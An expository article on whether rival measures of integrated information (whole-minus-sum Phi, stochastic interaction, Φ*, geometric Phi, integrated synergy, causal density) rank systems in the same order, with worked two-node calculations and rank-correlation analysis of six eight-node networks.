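# Do rival measures of integrated information rank systems in the same order?

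## What it means for two measures to agree on an order

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. It identifies consciousness with integrated information, which is the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Any physical system can have this property to some degree, and its amount is called Phi (Φ). The theory has prominent supporters and harsh critics, and a group of scholars called it pseudoscience in 2023. One need not accept the theory to ask whether its measures agree with each other.

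Tononi (2004) argued in *An information integration theory of consciousness* that consciousness needs both a large repertoire of states and parts that can't be separated without loss. A photodiode and a person in front of a screen can both distinguish light from dark, but the photodiode has only two states, while a person who sees darkness rules out every other scene the screen might have shown. A digital camera with a million photodiodes has a vast number of states, but no diode affects any other, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would not change its performance. To measure integration, Tononi imagined dividing a system into two parts, feeding random noise from each part into the other, and measuring how varied a response the noise produces. Φ is the result for the division across which the two parts affect each other least, allowing for their size.

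Tononi held that experience is integrated information, a fundamental, graded quantity like mass or charge, so he offered Φ as a measure of consciousness itself rather than of a symptom. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, keep that identity but calculate Φ differently. They start from five properties that they take to be true of every experience (it exists for its subject, and it is specific, unified, definite and structured) and turn each into a requirement on physical causes and effects. They look for the set of units that is hardest to reduce to its parts, then list the causes and effects that its subsets specify and the overlaps among these. They give each item a value for its own irreducibility and add the values up to get Φ, the quantity of experience. In version 3.0, Φ included only the items that the weakest cut affected (*Integrated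 information theory (IIT) 4.0*, preprint, 2022). So even within the theory, "Φ" refers to several quantities, depending on the version.

### Why there are substitutes

Version 3.0 of integrated information theory, set out in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), is the version researchers have used for tests on small networks. In *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) report that its computing time grows with n × 53ⁿ for n two-state elements, so each added element multiplies the work more than fiftyfold. They put the practical limit at roughly 10 to 12 elements, unless one makes special assumptions about the system. The calculation also needs the probability of passing from every state to every other, which for twelve elements means a table of nearly 17 million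 entries. Nobody has comparable data for a brain.

*The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (Barrett and Mediano, 2019) describes another difficulty. Under the theory, the observer cannot choose whether the elements are neurons or groups of neurons, or whether time is measured in milliseconds or seconds. The right grain is the one that gives the highest Φ, and no one has a practical way to search every grain. Faster computers have not removed this obstacle, and *Beyond mimicry*, a 2026 paper on evaluating intelligence in artificial systems, still describes practical use as limited to relatively small networks.

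Some researchers have responded by taking shortcuts in the original computation, and others by abandoning it while keeping the idea of a whole that exceeds its parts. Many of the resulting substitutes are dynamical measures, which need only the statistics of a system's ordinary activity, taken for instance from an EEG recording. Examples include whole-minus-sum Phi, stochastic interaction, decoder-based Phi and causal density, each of which uses a different formula to compare the whole with its parts.

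Albantakis and colleagues insist that information be evaluated over all possible states with equal weight, not over the states an observer happens to record. Tononi's own example shows how much this choice can matter. On his theory, a brain in which no neuron fired, but every neuron was ready to respond to a disturbance, would be conscious. A dynamical measure of that brain would be zero because the recording would be flat.

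Still, the substitutes have a common origin, so one would expect them to be similar. *Be careful what you measure*, a post on neuroscientist Anil Seth's blog NeuroBanter, says that conceptually similar measures should ideally behave similarly on test cases. The post also defends departing from the theory's own Φ as a compromise needed to get a measure that researchers can apply to data.

### Values and orders

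Two measures of the same thing may give equal values, as two good tape measures do. If their values differ, a rising function may still connect them, so that a higher value on one always goes with a higher value on the other. Converting centimetres to inches is such a function, and so is squaring positive numbers. The two measures then put every pair of systems in the same order. In the weakest form of agreement, they order most pairs the same way but not all, and no rising function connects them.

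How much one loses by keeping the order and giving up the values depends on the kind of scale. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished four kinds, of which the ordinal and the ratio scale matter here. Narens (1981) defines both by how one may change the numbers without misrepresenting what is measured. On a ratio scale, one may multiply them all by the same positive constant. For example, converting distances from kilometres to miles still leaves a route twice as long as another. On an ordinal scale, one may replace the numbers with any others that keep the order. In the scratch test for hardness, diamond scratches glass and glass scratches chalk. The labels 3, 2, 1 and 400, 5, 1 record this equally well, so "twice as hard" has no meaning on such a scale.

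Something measured on an ordinal scale may still come in amounts. The scratch test gives only an order of hardness, but other tests yield a ratio scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. An order from substitute measures could likewise be partial knowledge of a quantity that has more structure. If Φ is like mass, a system with a Φ of 4 has twice as much experience as a system with a Φ of 2. In one of Tononi's simulations, a network standing for a brain had a Φ of 61 bits, and 57 bits after he functionally disconnected its auditory part. The order shows only that the intact network has more, and it would be the same if the damaged one had 3 bits. Someone weighing one being's experience against another's would want to know how large the difference is.

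### Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ

Orders rarely match perfectly, so we need a number for how closely they match. Two such numbers are in common use, and both run from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

Spearman's ρ works with positions. Rank the n systems from lowest to highest on each measure, and let d be the difference between a system's two ranks. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

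Kendall's τ works with pairs. Go through every possible pair of systems and check whether the two measures put the same one on top. Without ties,

τ = (pairs ordered alike − pairs ordered oppositely) / (all pairs).

Here are four invented systems with their values on four invented measures. The lower rows compare each measure with W.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
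| System B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| System C | 3 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| System D | 10 | 100 | 8 | 1 |
| Spearman's ρ with W | | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Kendall's τ with W | | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Pairs ordered as on W | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

X is W squared. Their values for system D differ by a factor of ten, but both coefficients equal 1 because they depend only on rank. Y swaps B and C, so two systems are each off by one rank. Σd² is therefore 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Five of the six pairs agree, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 4/6. Z keeps A, B and C in order but moves D from the top to the bottom. Σd² is then 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12, so ρ is −0.2. Three pairs agree and three disagree, so τ is 0.

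τ is easier to interpret when the question is which of two systems has more integrated information. If two measures order a share p of the pairs the same way, then τ = p − (1 − p), so p = (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.67 means that the measures agree on five pairs in six. A τ of 0 means that they agree on half, as one would expect from tossing a coin.

ρ does not translate this way. Suppose a fifth measure put the systems in the rising order A, D, C, B. It too would agree with W on three pairs of six, but its ρ would be 0.2 and not −0.2, because squaring the rank differences penalises one long displacement more than several short ones. A ρ of 0.8 is therefore not 80 per cent of anything. This matters in practice, since Nilsen and colleagues report ρ for their comparisons between Φ and measures of other kinds. They chose it because they expected at most a rising relationship, and had no reason to expect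 a straight line.

Ties complicate both numbers. They are common with Φ because it is exactly zero for every system that divides into parts without loss, including any network whose connections all run one way. Spearman's method gives tied systems the average of the ranks they occupy, then takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Kendall's method leaves tied pairs out of the counts of agreeing and disagreeing pairs, and some versions also shrink the divisor. With ties, the formula for the share of pairs no longer holds exactly.

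A rank correlation depends on the set of systems compared as much as on the two measures. Removing D from the comparison between W and Y lowers ρ from 0.8 to 0.5 and τ from 0.67 to 0.33, though neither measure has changed. D was far above the rest on W and also highest on Y, so it supplied three pairs that were easy to order. A sample full of such pairs will make almost any two measures appear to agree closely.

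### Which things are in the order

A measure can rank different systems or different states of one system, and it may succeed at one but fail at the other. Two uncalibrated thermometers in different houses can each correctly rank the days in their own house from cold to warm, but comparing their readings won't show which house is warmer. Similarly, a measure might rank waking above deep sleep in every brain tested, yet be no guide to whether one brain has more Φ than another brain or a machine.

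"State" can mean a condition such as sleep, which lasts for hours, or the momentary pattern of which elements are on and which are off. A dynamical measure computed from a recording gives one value for the condition, pooled over many momentary patterns. Neither sense quite matches what a doctor means by a patient's level of consciousness, and the review *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional* warns against equating IIT's quantity with that clinical notion.

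IIT's treatment of a system's current state has changed. In 2004 Tononi called consciousness "a property of a system, not of a state", meaning that it depended on the system's capacity, the repertoire of states available to it. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) made integrated information depend on the current state. One of its examples has three connected elements, each of which switches on only if both of the others were on just before. If only the third element is now on, just one of the eight possible earlier states could have led there, so the system has generated log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about its past. If all three are off, four of the eight could have led there, so it has generated 1 bit. These figures don't yet subtract the information the parts generate alone, but integrated information also varies with the state. In the larger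 networks the paper examined, it was low when nearly all elements were silent or all were firing, and highest in between. Later versions of the theory keep this dependence on the current state.

One network can have more Φ than another at one moment and less at the next, so ranking them requires choosing which value to use. Nilsen and colleagues used the highest Φ that each network reaches in any of its states, and suggest thinking of this peak as the network's capacity for consciousness, as opposed to its current level. They had little choice, because the substitute measures they computed from records of activity give one number per network, not one for each moment.

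They also tried the mean over states. A change of scale can reverse the order of two networks' means without changing the order of their peaks. Suppose network P has a Φ of 0 in one state and 9 in the other, and network Q has 4 in both. P has the higher mean, 4.5 against 4. The square root of Φ keeps all the individual states in the same order because it is a rising function, but P now averages 1.5 and Q averages 2. Q therefore has the higher mean, although P still has the higher peak. Two measures can thus agree on the order of all individual states but disagree on the order of the networks' means.

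The practical question is whether a researcher who swapped one measure for another would change their mind about which of two systems has more integrated information. If τ were 1 for every pair of measures on every set of systems, the choice of measure would affect only the numbers, not the order. If τ were near 0, one measure's order would not help predict another's, and if τ were negative, the two would tend to rank systems in opposite orders. Agreement could also be partial. The measures might agree about large differences but not small ones, form groups that agree only internally, or agree about the conditions of a single brain but not about networks with different wiring. They might also agree with one another but not with IIT's own Φ, so agreement among the substitutes and agreement with the theory need separate evidence.

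## Six measures worked out on two connected nodes

Two connected nodes are the smallest system on which measures of integrated information can disagree. The pair can be split in only one way, so any disagreement must come from the formulas, not the choice of partition. *Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) plots six dynamical measures for such a pair before moving on to larger networks. One can also calculate exact values for the pair by hand.

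### Two measures from one formula

Call the parts A and B and the whole X, and let the subscript 0 stand for the state one step ago and 1 for the state now. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty about a state. H(X₀|X₁) is the uncertainty about the past that remains once the present is known. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(X₀;X₁) = H(X₀) − H(X₀|X₁).

Mutual information is symmetric, so the past gives as much information about the present as the present gives about the past. For the whole system, it is called the time-delayed mutual information, and it measures all the information the system carries from one step to the next, whether or not it is integrated.

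Balduzzi and Tononi's 2008 measure assumes that one step ago the system was equally likely to be in any of its possible states. It asks what the present state reveals about that past, beyond what each part reveals about its own past. Mediano and colleagues show that the average over present states can take either of two forms:

I(X₀;X₁) − I(A₀;A₁) − I(B₀;B₁)

H(A₀|A₁) + H(B₀|B₁) − H(X₀|X₁)

Writing each I in the first line as a difference of entropies shows that the first line equals the second plus H(X₀) − H(A₀) − H(B₀). If all past states are equally likely, the past states of A and B are independent, so H(X₀) = H(A₀) + H(B₀) and this extra term is zero.

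In a recording of ordinary activity, however, some states occur more often than others, and the parts are usually correlated. H(A) + H(B) then exceeds H(X) by I(A;B), the mutual information between the parts at a single moment. The two lines therefore give different numbers, and the 2008 formula provides no basis for choosing between them.

Adam Barrett and Anil Seth proposed a measure based on each line in 2011. The first line gives whole-minus-sum Phi, which is the predictive information lost when one splits the system. The second gives stochastic interaction, which is the uncertainty about the past gained when one splits the system. Nihat Ay had already introduced stochastic interaction in work that had nothing to do with IIT. For a system whose statistics do not change over time,

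stochastic interaction = whole-minus-sum Phi + I(A₁;B₁).

The added term is never negative, so stochastic interaction is never lower than whole-minus-sum Phi. Whole-minus-sum Phi can fall below zero because it subtracts the same information twice when both parts carry it. The physicist Max Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, gives the example of two bits that never change and never affect each other, but happen to be equal. The whole preserves one bit of information about its past and so does each part, so whole-minus-sum Phi is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Stochastic interaction adds back the one bit that the parts share, which gives 0, and that seems right for two things that don't interact. Mediano and colleagues suggest reading whole-minus-sum Phi as a balance that is negative when the parts' information mostly overlaps and positive when it is mostly complementary.

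Mediano and colleagues also list stochastic interaction, apparently by mistake, as the only one of the six measures that changes when one rescales the variables, say from volts to microvolts. If this were true, the order of two recordings could depend on the units. But rescaling changes the sum of the parts' entropies by exactly as much as it changes the entropy of the whole, so the changes cancel. Their equation above implies the same, since it expresses stochastic interaction entirely in terms of mutual informations, which don't depend on units.

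### Four other comparisons of whole and parts

Virgil Griffith proposed integrated synergy, ψ, in 2014:

ψ = I(X₀;X₁) − I∪(A₀,B₀;X₁).

The subtracted term, I∪, is everything one can learn about the present of the whole from A's past and B's past without combining them. The remainder is synergy, the information available only from the two together. For example, suppose a lamp lights when two switches are in different positions. If each switch is independently and equally likely to be up or down, we can't predict the lamp any better by knowing one position, but we can predict it with certainty by knowing both, so all of this information is synergy.

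Calculating I∪ requires a definition of how much the parts' information overlaps, and researchers have not agreed on one. For Gaussian systems, Mediano and colleagues assume that the more informative part provides all the information that the less informative part does, so I∪ is the larger of I(A₀;X₁) and I(B₀;X₁). Another definition could give a different ψ for the same system, so ψ is a family of measures.

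Decoder-based Phi comes from *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015), by Masafumi Oizumi and four co-authors:

Φ* = I(X₀;X₁) − I*.

Suppose someone infers the system's past from its present using a wrong model, in which A's present depends only on A's past and B's present only on B's past. The only correction they can make is to raise all the model's probabilities to a power β, which makes the model more confident if β is above 1 and less confident if it is below. I* is the most information they can extract with this model, and Φ* is the information they lose by using it, which equals the full time-delayed mutual information minus I*. Since I* always lies between zero and the full mutual information, Φ* does too.

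Geometric Phi, ΦG, is the work of Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015), in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*. They measure an interaction by cutting it out of a model and seeing how far the best remaining model is from the real system:

ΦG = min D(p‖q), over all q in which A₁ depends on X₀ only through A₀, and B₁ only through B₀.

Here p is the system's actual joint distribution of past and present. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average penalty for describing data from p with a model built for q. The cut removes the influence of A's past on B's present and of B's past on A's present, but the model may still include correlations between A and B at the same moment. ΦG has no closed formula, and Mediano and colleagues found it much harder to calculate than the other measures.

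Causal density (CD) has older roots. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed testing whether one time series influences another by asking whether it improves predictions of the other. Causal density averages such influences over all directed pairs of elements. For two nodes,

CD = ½ [I(A₀;B₁|B₀) + I(B₀;A₁|A₀)].

Each term in causal density is a transfer entropy, the information one node's past gives about the other node's present beyond what that node's own past gives. In larger systems, the calculation also conditions on the pasts of all the remaining elements. Causal density does not directly compare a whole with its parts, but Mediano and colleagues included it because researchers use it for similar purposes.

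### Two nodes with shared noise

In the model that Mediano and colleagues used, each node adds up the same inputs:

A₁ = 0.4 A₀ + 0.4 B₀ + noise

B₁ = 0.4 A₀ + 0.4 B₀ + noise

Each node receives Gaussian noise with variance 1, drawn anew at every step, and the correlation between the two noises is c. The noises are independent if c is 0 and partly correlated if c is 0.5, as they would be if some of the noise came from a common source. The two systems have the same wiring and differ only in c, so we can compare which has more integrated information under each measure.

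We first need the nodes' variance v and their covariance k. Let s = v + k. The input that the nodes share, 0.4(A₀ + B₀), has variance 0.32s. It contributes equally to v and k, so

v = 1 + 0.32s and k = c + 0.32s.

Adding these gives s = (1 + c)/0.36. For c = 0, v is 1.889 and k is 0.889. For c = 0.5, v is 2.333 and k is 1.833.

For Gaussian variables, mutual information is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the spread before learning something to the spread after. The spread of one variable is its variance. The spread of the pair is the determinant of its covariance matrix, v² − k², which is smaller when the nodes are correlated. The results are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

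*Time-delayed mutual information.* Before we know the previous state, the spread of the pair is v² − k² = (1 − c²)/0.36. Once we know that state, only the noise is uncertain, with spread 1 − c². The ratio of the two spreads is 1/0.36 for any c, so the measure equals ½ ln(1/0.36) = 0.511 nats in both systems.

*Whole-minus-sum Phi.* The correlation between a node's present and its own past is 0.4s/v. For c = 0 this is 0.588, which gives 0.212 nats per node, or 0.425 for both. Subtracting that total from the whole system's 0.511 nats leaves 0.086. For c = 0.5 the correlation rises to 0.714 and the total for the two nodes to 0.714 nats, which is more than the whole system's, so the result is −0.203. Shared noise makes each node more informative about the other, so each node's past alone predicts its present better, and the sum counts the overlapping information twice.

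*Stochastic interaction* is whole-minus-sum Phi plus the mutual information between the nodes at one moment. The correlation between the nodes at one moment is k/v, which is 0.471 for c = 0 and 0.786 for c = 0.5, giving mutual informations of 0.125 and 0.480 nats. Stochastic interaction is therefore 0.211 nats for c = 0 and 0.277 nats for c = 0.5.

*Integrated synergy.* By symmetry, each node's past gives 0.318 nats of information about the present of the pair when c = 0, and 0.424 nats when c = 0.5. Subtracting these values from 0.511 gives a ψ of 0.193 and 0.087, respectively.

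*Causal density.* The variance of a node's present given only its own past is 1.235 for c = 0 and 1.143 for c = 0.5. Given the other node's past as well, it is 1 in both cases. The transfer in each direction is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two variances, which is 0.106 for c = 0 and 0.067 for c = 0.5. Causal density is the average over both directions, so it has the same values.

*Decoder-based Phi* (Φ*) requires a search for the best β. This is about 0.88 for c = 0 and 0.71 for c = 0.5, so the mistaken decoder works best when its probabilities are slightly less confident than its model implies. I* is 0.364 for c = 0 and 0.476 for c = 0.5, while Φ* falls from 0.147 to 0.035. This fall fits the one Mediano and colleagues report. They also found that the original article on Φ* had correct simulations but a wrong Gaussian formula, and they derived a correct formula.

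*Geometric Phi.* In the cut model, each node keeps only a link to itself, of some strength b. It helps to follow the sum A + B and the difference A − B separately. In the real system, 0.8 of the sum carries over to the next step and none of the difference does. In the cut model, the fraction b of each carries over. The penalty is

½ ln{[1 + (0.8 − b)²/0.36] × (1 + b²)},

where the first bracket is for the sum and the second for the difference. It is lowest when b is about 0.63, where it equals 0.206. The noise correlation c does not appear in this expression, so ΦG is 0.206 in both systems.

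The table collects these values and adds what happens as c approaches 1.

| | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c approaching 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-delayed mutual information | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Whole-minus-sum Phi | 0.086 | −0.203 | −0.511 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.211 | 0.277 | grows without limit |
| ψ | 0.193 | 0.087 | 0 |
| Φ* | 0.147 | 0.035 | 0 |
| ΦG | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Causal density | 0.106 | 0.067 | 0 |

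Of the first two systems, four measures give a higher value to the one with independent noise, stochastic interaction gives a higher value to the one with shared noise, and ΦG gives both the same value, so all three possible orderings occur. The disagreement extends beyond the value 0.5, since Mediano and colleagues found that stochastic interaction rises steadily with c, while whole-minus-sum Phi, ψ, Φ* and causal density fall steadily. Across any set of these two-node systems that differ only in c, Kendall's τ between stochastic interaction and each of those four measures would be −1.

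In this model, stochastic interaction equals the transfer from A to B, plus the transfer from B to A, plus the mutual information between the two noises. With independent noise, the mutual information is zero and the two transfers add up to 0.211. At c = 0.5, the transfers add up to only 0.1335, but the mutual information between the noises adds 0.1438, which brings the total to 0.277. Stochastic interaction and causal density capture the same flow between the nodes, but they give opposite orders because stochastic interaction also includes the noise the nodes share.

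Whole-minus-sum Phi is negative for every c above about 0.15, and researchers often reject it because it can be negative. Yet it ranks these systems in the same order as ψ, Φ* and causal density. Negative values are a problem for measuring the amount of integration, but they don't necessarily change the ranking.

### When the nodes become copies

As c approaches 1, both nodes receive nearly the same noise as well as the same input, so they become nearly identical and the whole is just a collection of copies of its parts. Mediano and colleagues argue that a good dynamical measure should therefore tend to zero, and only ψ, Φ* and causal density do so.

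The formulas show why these three pass. If A and B are copies, either node's past contains all the information in both, so combining them adds nothing and ψ vanishes. Neither node's past improves predictions of the other, so causal density vanishes. The decoder that ignores the links also loses nothing, provided β is set to ½. It treats the nodes as independent and so counts the same evidence twice, and setting β to ½ corrects this by halving the weight of that evidence.

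Whole-minus-sum Phi counts the 0.511 nats once for the whole and subtracts them once for each copy, so it ends at −0.511. Stochastic interaction grows without limit because the mutual information between the noises does. ΦG stays the same because it measures a shrinking error relative to shrinking noise. As the nodes become alike, the difference between them becomes tiny. In the real system that difference disappears at each step, while in the cut model part of it survives. This error is tiny, but so is the noise in the difference, and the error stays as large as before relative to that noise. This may hold only for Gaussian systems, since Mediano and colleagues pass on a reviewer's remark that ΦG does fall as noise correlation rises when the states are discrete.

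The measures that fail may still be defensible. Tegmark considers two bits that always equal each other but take a fresh random value at every step. The past gives no information about the present, yet stochastic interaction is 1 bit. This is because the present state of each part leaves one bit of uncertainty about that part's past, for a total of two, while the present state of the whole leaves only one. One can object to this value because no information has passed between the parts, or defend it because shared information flowing into both parts links them. Tegmark calls the question debatable. The defence of ΦG is simpler. Oizumi and colleagues designed it to measure causal interactions between parts, and in the two-node model the wiring that produces these interactions is the same at every c.

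The test is reasonable if one wants to know how the system's activity depends on having two distinct parts, but less obviously so if one wants to know about the mechanism. Mediano and colleagues acknowledge that measures computed from ordinary activity describe dynamics and not mechanism. The choice between the orders therefore depends on a view of what integration is that can't be derived from the numbers.

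### Why an inequality does not give an order

Some of the measures have a fixed relation to each other. ΦG, for instance, is never higher than stochastic interaction. In Oizumi and colleagues' framework, each is the divergence from the real system to the nearest model in a certain set. Both sets contain only models that cut the links between the parts, but the models for stochastic interaction must also make the noise in A independent of the noise in B. The set for ΦG therefore contains the whole set for stochastic interaction, so its nearest model can't be farther away.

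In the two-node model, the real noises are independent at c = 0, but ΦG is still slightly lower than stochastic interaction, 0.206 against 0.211. Both nodes receive the same input from the pair, so when a model leaves out the links between them, its errors about A and B are correlated. A model for ΦG can represent that correlation as shared noise, while a model for stochastic interaction can't. As c rises, the real noises become correlated too, and the gap between the two measures widens.

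Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi (2017), in *Geometry of Information Integration*, examined four proposed measures in this way and found hierarchies among them. It is tempting to think that measures with such a close relation must also rank systems alike. They need not, as two invented systems show:

| | ΦG | Stochastic interaction |
|---|---|---|
| System P | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| System Q | 0.20 | 0.30 |

ΦG is lower than stochastic interaction in each row, as it must be. But the two measures rank P and Q in opposite orders, since Q has the higher ΦG and P has the higher stochastic interaction. The inequality only relates the two measures within a single system, so it doesn't determine whether they rank different systems in the same order.

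The inequality does guarantee that both measures rank two systems in the same order when one system's stochastic interaction is below the other's ΦG. For example, if P's stochastic interaction were only 0.15, it would be below Q's ΦG of 0.20. P's ΦG could then be at most 0.15 and Q's stochastic interaction at least 0.20, so both measures would rank Q higher.

A shared upper bound does even less to make the measures rank systems alike. Mediano and colleagues prove that ψ, Φ*, ΦG and causal density never exceed the time-delayed mutual information, as one would expect if integrated information is part of the total. In the two-node model this bound is 0.511 nats at every c, but as c increases, ψ, Φ* and causal density fall while ΦG stays constant. Stochastic interaction can exceed the bound, and does at c = 0.8, where it is 0.571 nats.

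Φ* also seems never to exceed stochastic interaction. Tegmark calculated both for 3,000 randomly generated systems and found Φ* lower each time, usually by a small amount, but he did not prove the inequality. The values in the two-node model also fit it (0.147 is below 0.211, and 0.035 is below 0.277), but they are far apart at c = 0.5, and the two measures rank the systems in opposite orders. Tegmark notes that Φ* can be far below stochastic interaction when correlated noise outweighs causal influence. He drew every probability in his systems at random, which rarely produces strongly correlated noise, so his sample was unlikely to show much disagreement between the two measures.

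### How many measures are possible

These six are a selection of the possible measures, which Tegmark set out to list systematically. He proposed approximating the system by two parts that evolve separately, and measuring how bad the best approximation is. This requires several choices.

- There are five ways to construct the separated version. One can replace each part's input from the other with noise, drawn either uniformly or from the other part's usual activity. One can instead look for the separation that fits best, and there are three versions of this.
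- There are twelve ways to set up the comparison. One can compare predictions about the past and future together, about the future only, about one part's future or about one part's past. For each of these four, one can take the current state as known, as unknown, or as known only through the separate statistics of the parts.
- There are seven ways to measure the distance between the true and the approximate probabilities. They include the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the mismatched decoding behind Φ*, and the earth mover's distance of IIT 3.0, which measures how far one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

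Together these allow 5 × 12 × 7 = 420 measures. Most are undefined, zero for every system, or the same as another measure. For example, the best-fitting separation already predicts each part's average behaviour perfectly, so a measure based only on that behaviour is always zero. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance, 21 distinct formulas remain.

Tegmark then proposes that a measure of integration should never be negative, should be finite for continuous quantities such as voltages, and should be zero when the parts don't interact. It also should not be zero for every deterministic system. This last requirement excludes the measures that refit the separation to each known state. Once the current state of a deterministic system is known, its future is certain, so these measures are always zero for such a system. He rules out others because they can be positive when the parts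 don't interact, or because in practice they are close to zero for almost everything. He also considers how easy each measure is to interpret and calculate.

Of the nine remaining candidates, six respond to influence in only one direction. Some are zero when a part sends information without receiving any, as the retina does to the rest of the brain, and others are zero when a part receives information without sending any. Under IIT, a conscious system must affect itself, so a measure must be zero in both cases. Tegmark therefore pairs these six measures and takes the lower value in each pair. His final list has seven entries, including the measure from IIT 3.0, which he discusses separately.

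Some of the 420 choices have little effect on how systems rank. Tegmark found that the two kinds of noise and the best-fitting separation usually give similar values. In one of his examples, where two parts exchange states at every step, several shortlisted measures give values about twice as high as another. If that factor were the same for every system, it would not change the ranking.

The measures on the final list still differ in other ways, so requiring each measure to meet certain conditions evidently does not ensure that they agree with each other. The list includes Φ* and a form of stochastic interaction that is equivalent to the original for steady activity, and these two order the two-node systems in opposite ways. Both are also positive for a pair of nodes with a single one-way link, for which IIT's own Phi is zero. Either measure could therefore rank a strong one-way link above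 a weak two-way connection, while IIT would rank the two-way connection higher if its Phi were above zero.

The list also omits whole-minus-sum Phi because it can be negative, although it orders the two-node systems just as Φ* does. Mediano and colleagues point out that ψ and ΦG fall outside the classification because neither compares the system with a product of separate parts. Krohn and Ostwald, in *Computing Integrated Information* (2016), object that Tegmark never derives Φ for a whole system as IIT defines it. His Φ is closer to the irreducibility of a single mechanism, which is only one part of the theory's calculation.

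## Six eight-node networks ranked by each measure

The two-node model shows how the measures respond to shared noise, but not how they rank networks with different wiring. Mediano and colleagues therefore compared six such networks, each with eight nodes, and write that "the measures largely agree on the ranking". But they conclude in the abstract that "no two measures show consistent agreement across all analyses", and in a post on NeuroBanter, Seth calls this divergence the most striking finding. The two quoted statements are both accurate, because the agreement on the six networks depends on conditions that the other analyses change.

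### The networks and the table

The nodes update as in the two-node model, and their noises are independent. The six networks are:

- A, in which every node sends to all seven others
- B, a network bred for high whole-minus-sum Phi, in which every node has two inputs of equal strength
- C, a network bred for the same purpose, in which the strength of the links can vary from node to node
- D, a ring in which each node exchanges signals with both neighbours
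- E, a "small-world" network, which is D with two long-range connections added
- F, a ring in which each node sends only to the next one

B and C come from Barrett and Seth's *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* (2011), which introduced whole-minus-sum Phi. Barrett and Seth used a genetic algorithm that kept a population of 30 networks and, in each of 200 generations, favoured those with the highest Phi and altered their wiring at random.

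Stronger links carry more information however the nodes are wired, so Mediano and colleagues scaled all six networks to a spectral radius of 0.9. The spectral radius is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, and an eigenvalue is the factor by which the links multiply a particular pattern of activity from one step to the next. If the spectral radius reached 1, the activity would never settle into steady statistics. For each measure, they took the lowest value over only the 35 ways to divide the eight nodes into two groups of four.

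They print only the resulting ranks, with the values in a chart:

| | Highest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΦG | F | C | D | E | B | A |
| ψ | F | C | D | E | B | A |
| Whole-minus-sum Phi | F | C | B | E | D | A |
| Φ* | F | C | B | E | D | A |
| Stochastic interaction | C | F | B | D | E | A |
| Causal density | C | F | B | D | E | A |
| *For comparison:* | | | | | | |
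| Time-delayed mutual information | F | C | D | E | B | A |
| Average correlation between nodes | C | B | A | E | D | F |
| Small-world index | C | E | B | A | D | F |

The six measures produce only three different orders. All six rank F and C above B, D and E, and rank A last, so 11 of the 15 pairs of networks are in the same order under every measure. The order of the other four pairs (F and C, B and D, B and E, and D and E) depends on the measure.

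| | Pairs ordered alike | Kendall's τ | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΦG or ψ with whole-minus-sum Phi or Φ* | 12 of 15 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| ΦG or ψ with stochastic interaction or causal density | 12 of 15 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Whole-minus-sum Phi or Φ* with stochastic interaction or causal density | 13 of 15 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Swapping one measure for another changes the order of at most three of the 15 pairs, but these are the pairs that are hardest to rank. ΦG and ψ rank B, D and E in exactly the reverse order from whole-minus-sum Phi and Φ*.

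The article is inconsistent about Φ*. The text describes a "remarkable alignment" of Φ* with ΦG, ψ and time-delayed mutual information, but the printed row for Φ* matches whole-minus-sum Phi. One of the two must be an error. The count of 11 unanimous pairs is the same either way, because whole-minus-sum Phi already breaks unanimity on every pair where the printed Φ* row does.

Stochastic interaction and causal density rank these networks identically because of their formulas. With independent noise, stochastic interaction across a split is the sum of the transfers in the two directions, and causal density is their average. Stochastic interaction is therefore exactly twice causal density for every split of these networks, so the six measures could give at most five different rankings.

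### How much six networks can establish

Six networks can be ranked in 720 orders. Of these, 49 differ from any given order on three pairs of networks or fewer, so a random ranking would match ΦG at least as closely as whole-minus-sum Phi does about 7 per cent of the time. It would match as closely as the two most similar orders in the table do about 3 per cent of the time. Six networks are therefore too few to show much about how closely the measures agree in general.

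The result also depends on network A, which is in five of the 11 pairs that all the measures rank the same way. Without it, the measures all agree on six of the remaining ten pairs, the two τ values of 0.60 fall to 0.40, and the 0.73 falls to 0.60.

The six are also not a fair sample of networks. Four are textbook shapes, and the other two were selected for high whole-minus-sum Phi. Barrett and Seth made random changes to the wiring of C, one of the selected networks, one change at a time. More than a fifth of the changes cut its Phi by half or more, so a network that looks much like C could rank far below it.

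Some of the disputed pairs may be close to ties. Barrett and Seth calculated whole-minus-sum Phi for a two-way ring and for three versions of it with added shortcuts, all with links of strength 0.25. The plain ring had 0.1283 nats, and the others had between 0.1266 and 0.1294. If D and E are this close, the measures' disagreement about them hardly matters. Across all nine networks in that article, whole-minus-sum Phi and stochastic interaction rank 34 of 36 pairs in the same order (τ = 0.89). Both exceptions pair the plain ring with a version that has shortcuts.

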